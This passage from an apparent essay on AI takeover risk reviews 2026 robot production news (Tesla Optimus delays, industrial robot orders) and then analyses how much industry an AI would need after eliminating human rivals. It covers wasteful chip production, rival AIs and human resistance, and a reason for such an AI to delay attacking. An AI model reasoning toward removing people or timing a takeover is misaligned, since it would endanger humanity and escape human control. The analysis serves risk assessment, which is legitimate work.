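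Today's robots can't. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth to robots that greet, guide or serve visitors in places such as theme parks and shops, while those in factories and warehouses are still at the proof-of-concept stage. In *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, Lambert (2026) reports that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in August, about ten times as many as in the spring. But their hands were fragile, parts didn't line up, and suppliers couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla used most of the robots for testing and training, and those that worked in its factories did specific programmed tasks under supervision.

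In October, Musk postponed deliveries of Tesla's Optimus robot to outside customers until about the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla still has to improve the AI and the mechanical parts, and to build robots that keep working for longer than a month. Tesla has already installed most of a production line meant to build a million robots a year.

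Tesla is more positive about its progress. It told shareholders that the new line's robots were its first of production quality, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. It plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks to improve the AI, which would address what Cotra sees as robots' main problem, their lack of good brains. The trouble with hands and wear supports Lee, because a robot that lasts a month is no use for building more robots, however many Tesla can make.

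Ordinary industrial robots are spreading as well. American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026) reports that companies in the United States and Canada ordered 28,984 robots in the first nine months of the year. In the third quarter, semiconductor, electronics and photonics companies ordered nearly twice as many as a year earlier. This is some evidence for Cotra's expectation that the chip industry will automate itself. However, most of these robots are specialised machines of the kind Lee thinks will keep needing people beside them.

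### When an AI can afford waste

A later post in Planned Obsolescence defines three levels of automation that help separate needing industry from needing efficient industry. At *adequacy*, machines can barely keep producing without human help, even if output collapses. At *parity*, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. Cotra warns that nobody may notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its work to machines that could barely do it.

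An AI with no surviving opponents could get by with merely adequate production of chips, power and robots. For example, it could make chips with electron beams, which draw circuits very slowly but need simpler machines than the best current methods. A company would go bankrupt building millions of these machines to make up for their low speed, but the AI might accept chips that cost 100 times as much or took 30 years to improve, as long as it replaced them faster than they failed.

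The same waste becomes dangerous when the AI has a rival, which might be a human government with its own obedient AI or another AI with different goals. If two sides start with equal industries, and one doubles its output every year while the other takes two years, the faster side will produce four times as much as the slower one after four years. Binder notes that a two-year head start also gives a fourfold advantage when output doubles every year.

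Resistance has a similar effect even if the people resisting have no factories. Suppose they destroy a fifth of the AI's million chips each year, on top of the fifth that wear out. The AI then needs 400,000 replacements a year, and at an 8 percent yield it has to start 5 million chips to get them. It would also have to build robots to serve as guards and repair crews.

An AI that removed every rival could therefore survive with much worse industry than it would otherwise need. But if it attacked before its industry could sustain it, it would have to rely on stockpiles or captive workers until then. That gives it another reason to wait, as the AI in AI 2027 does.
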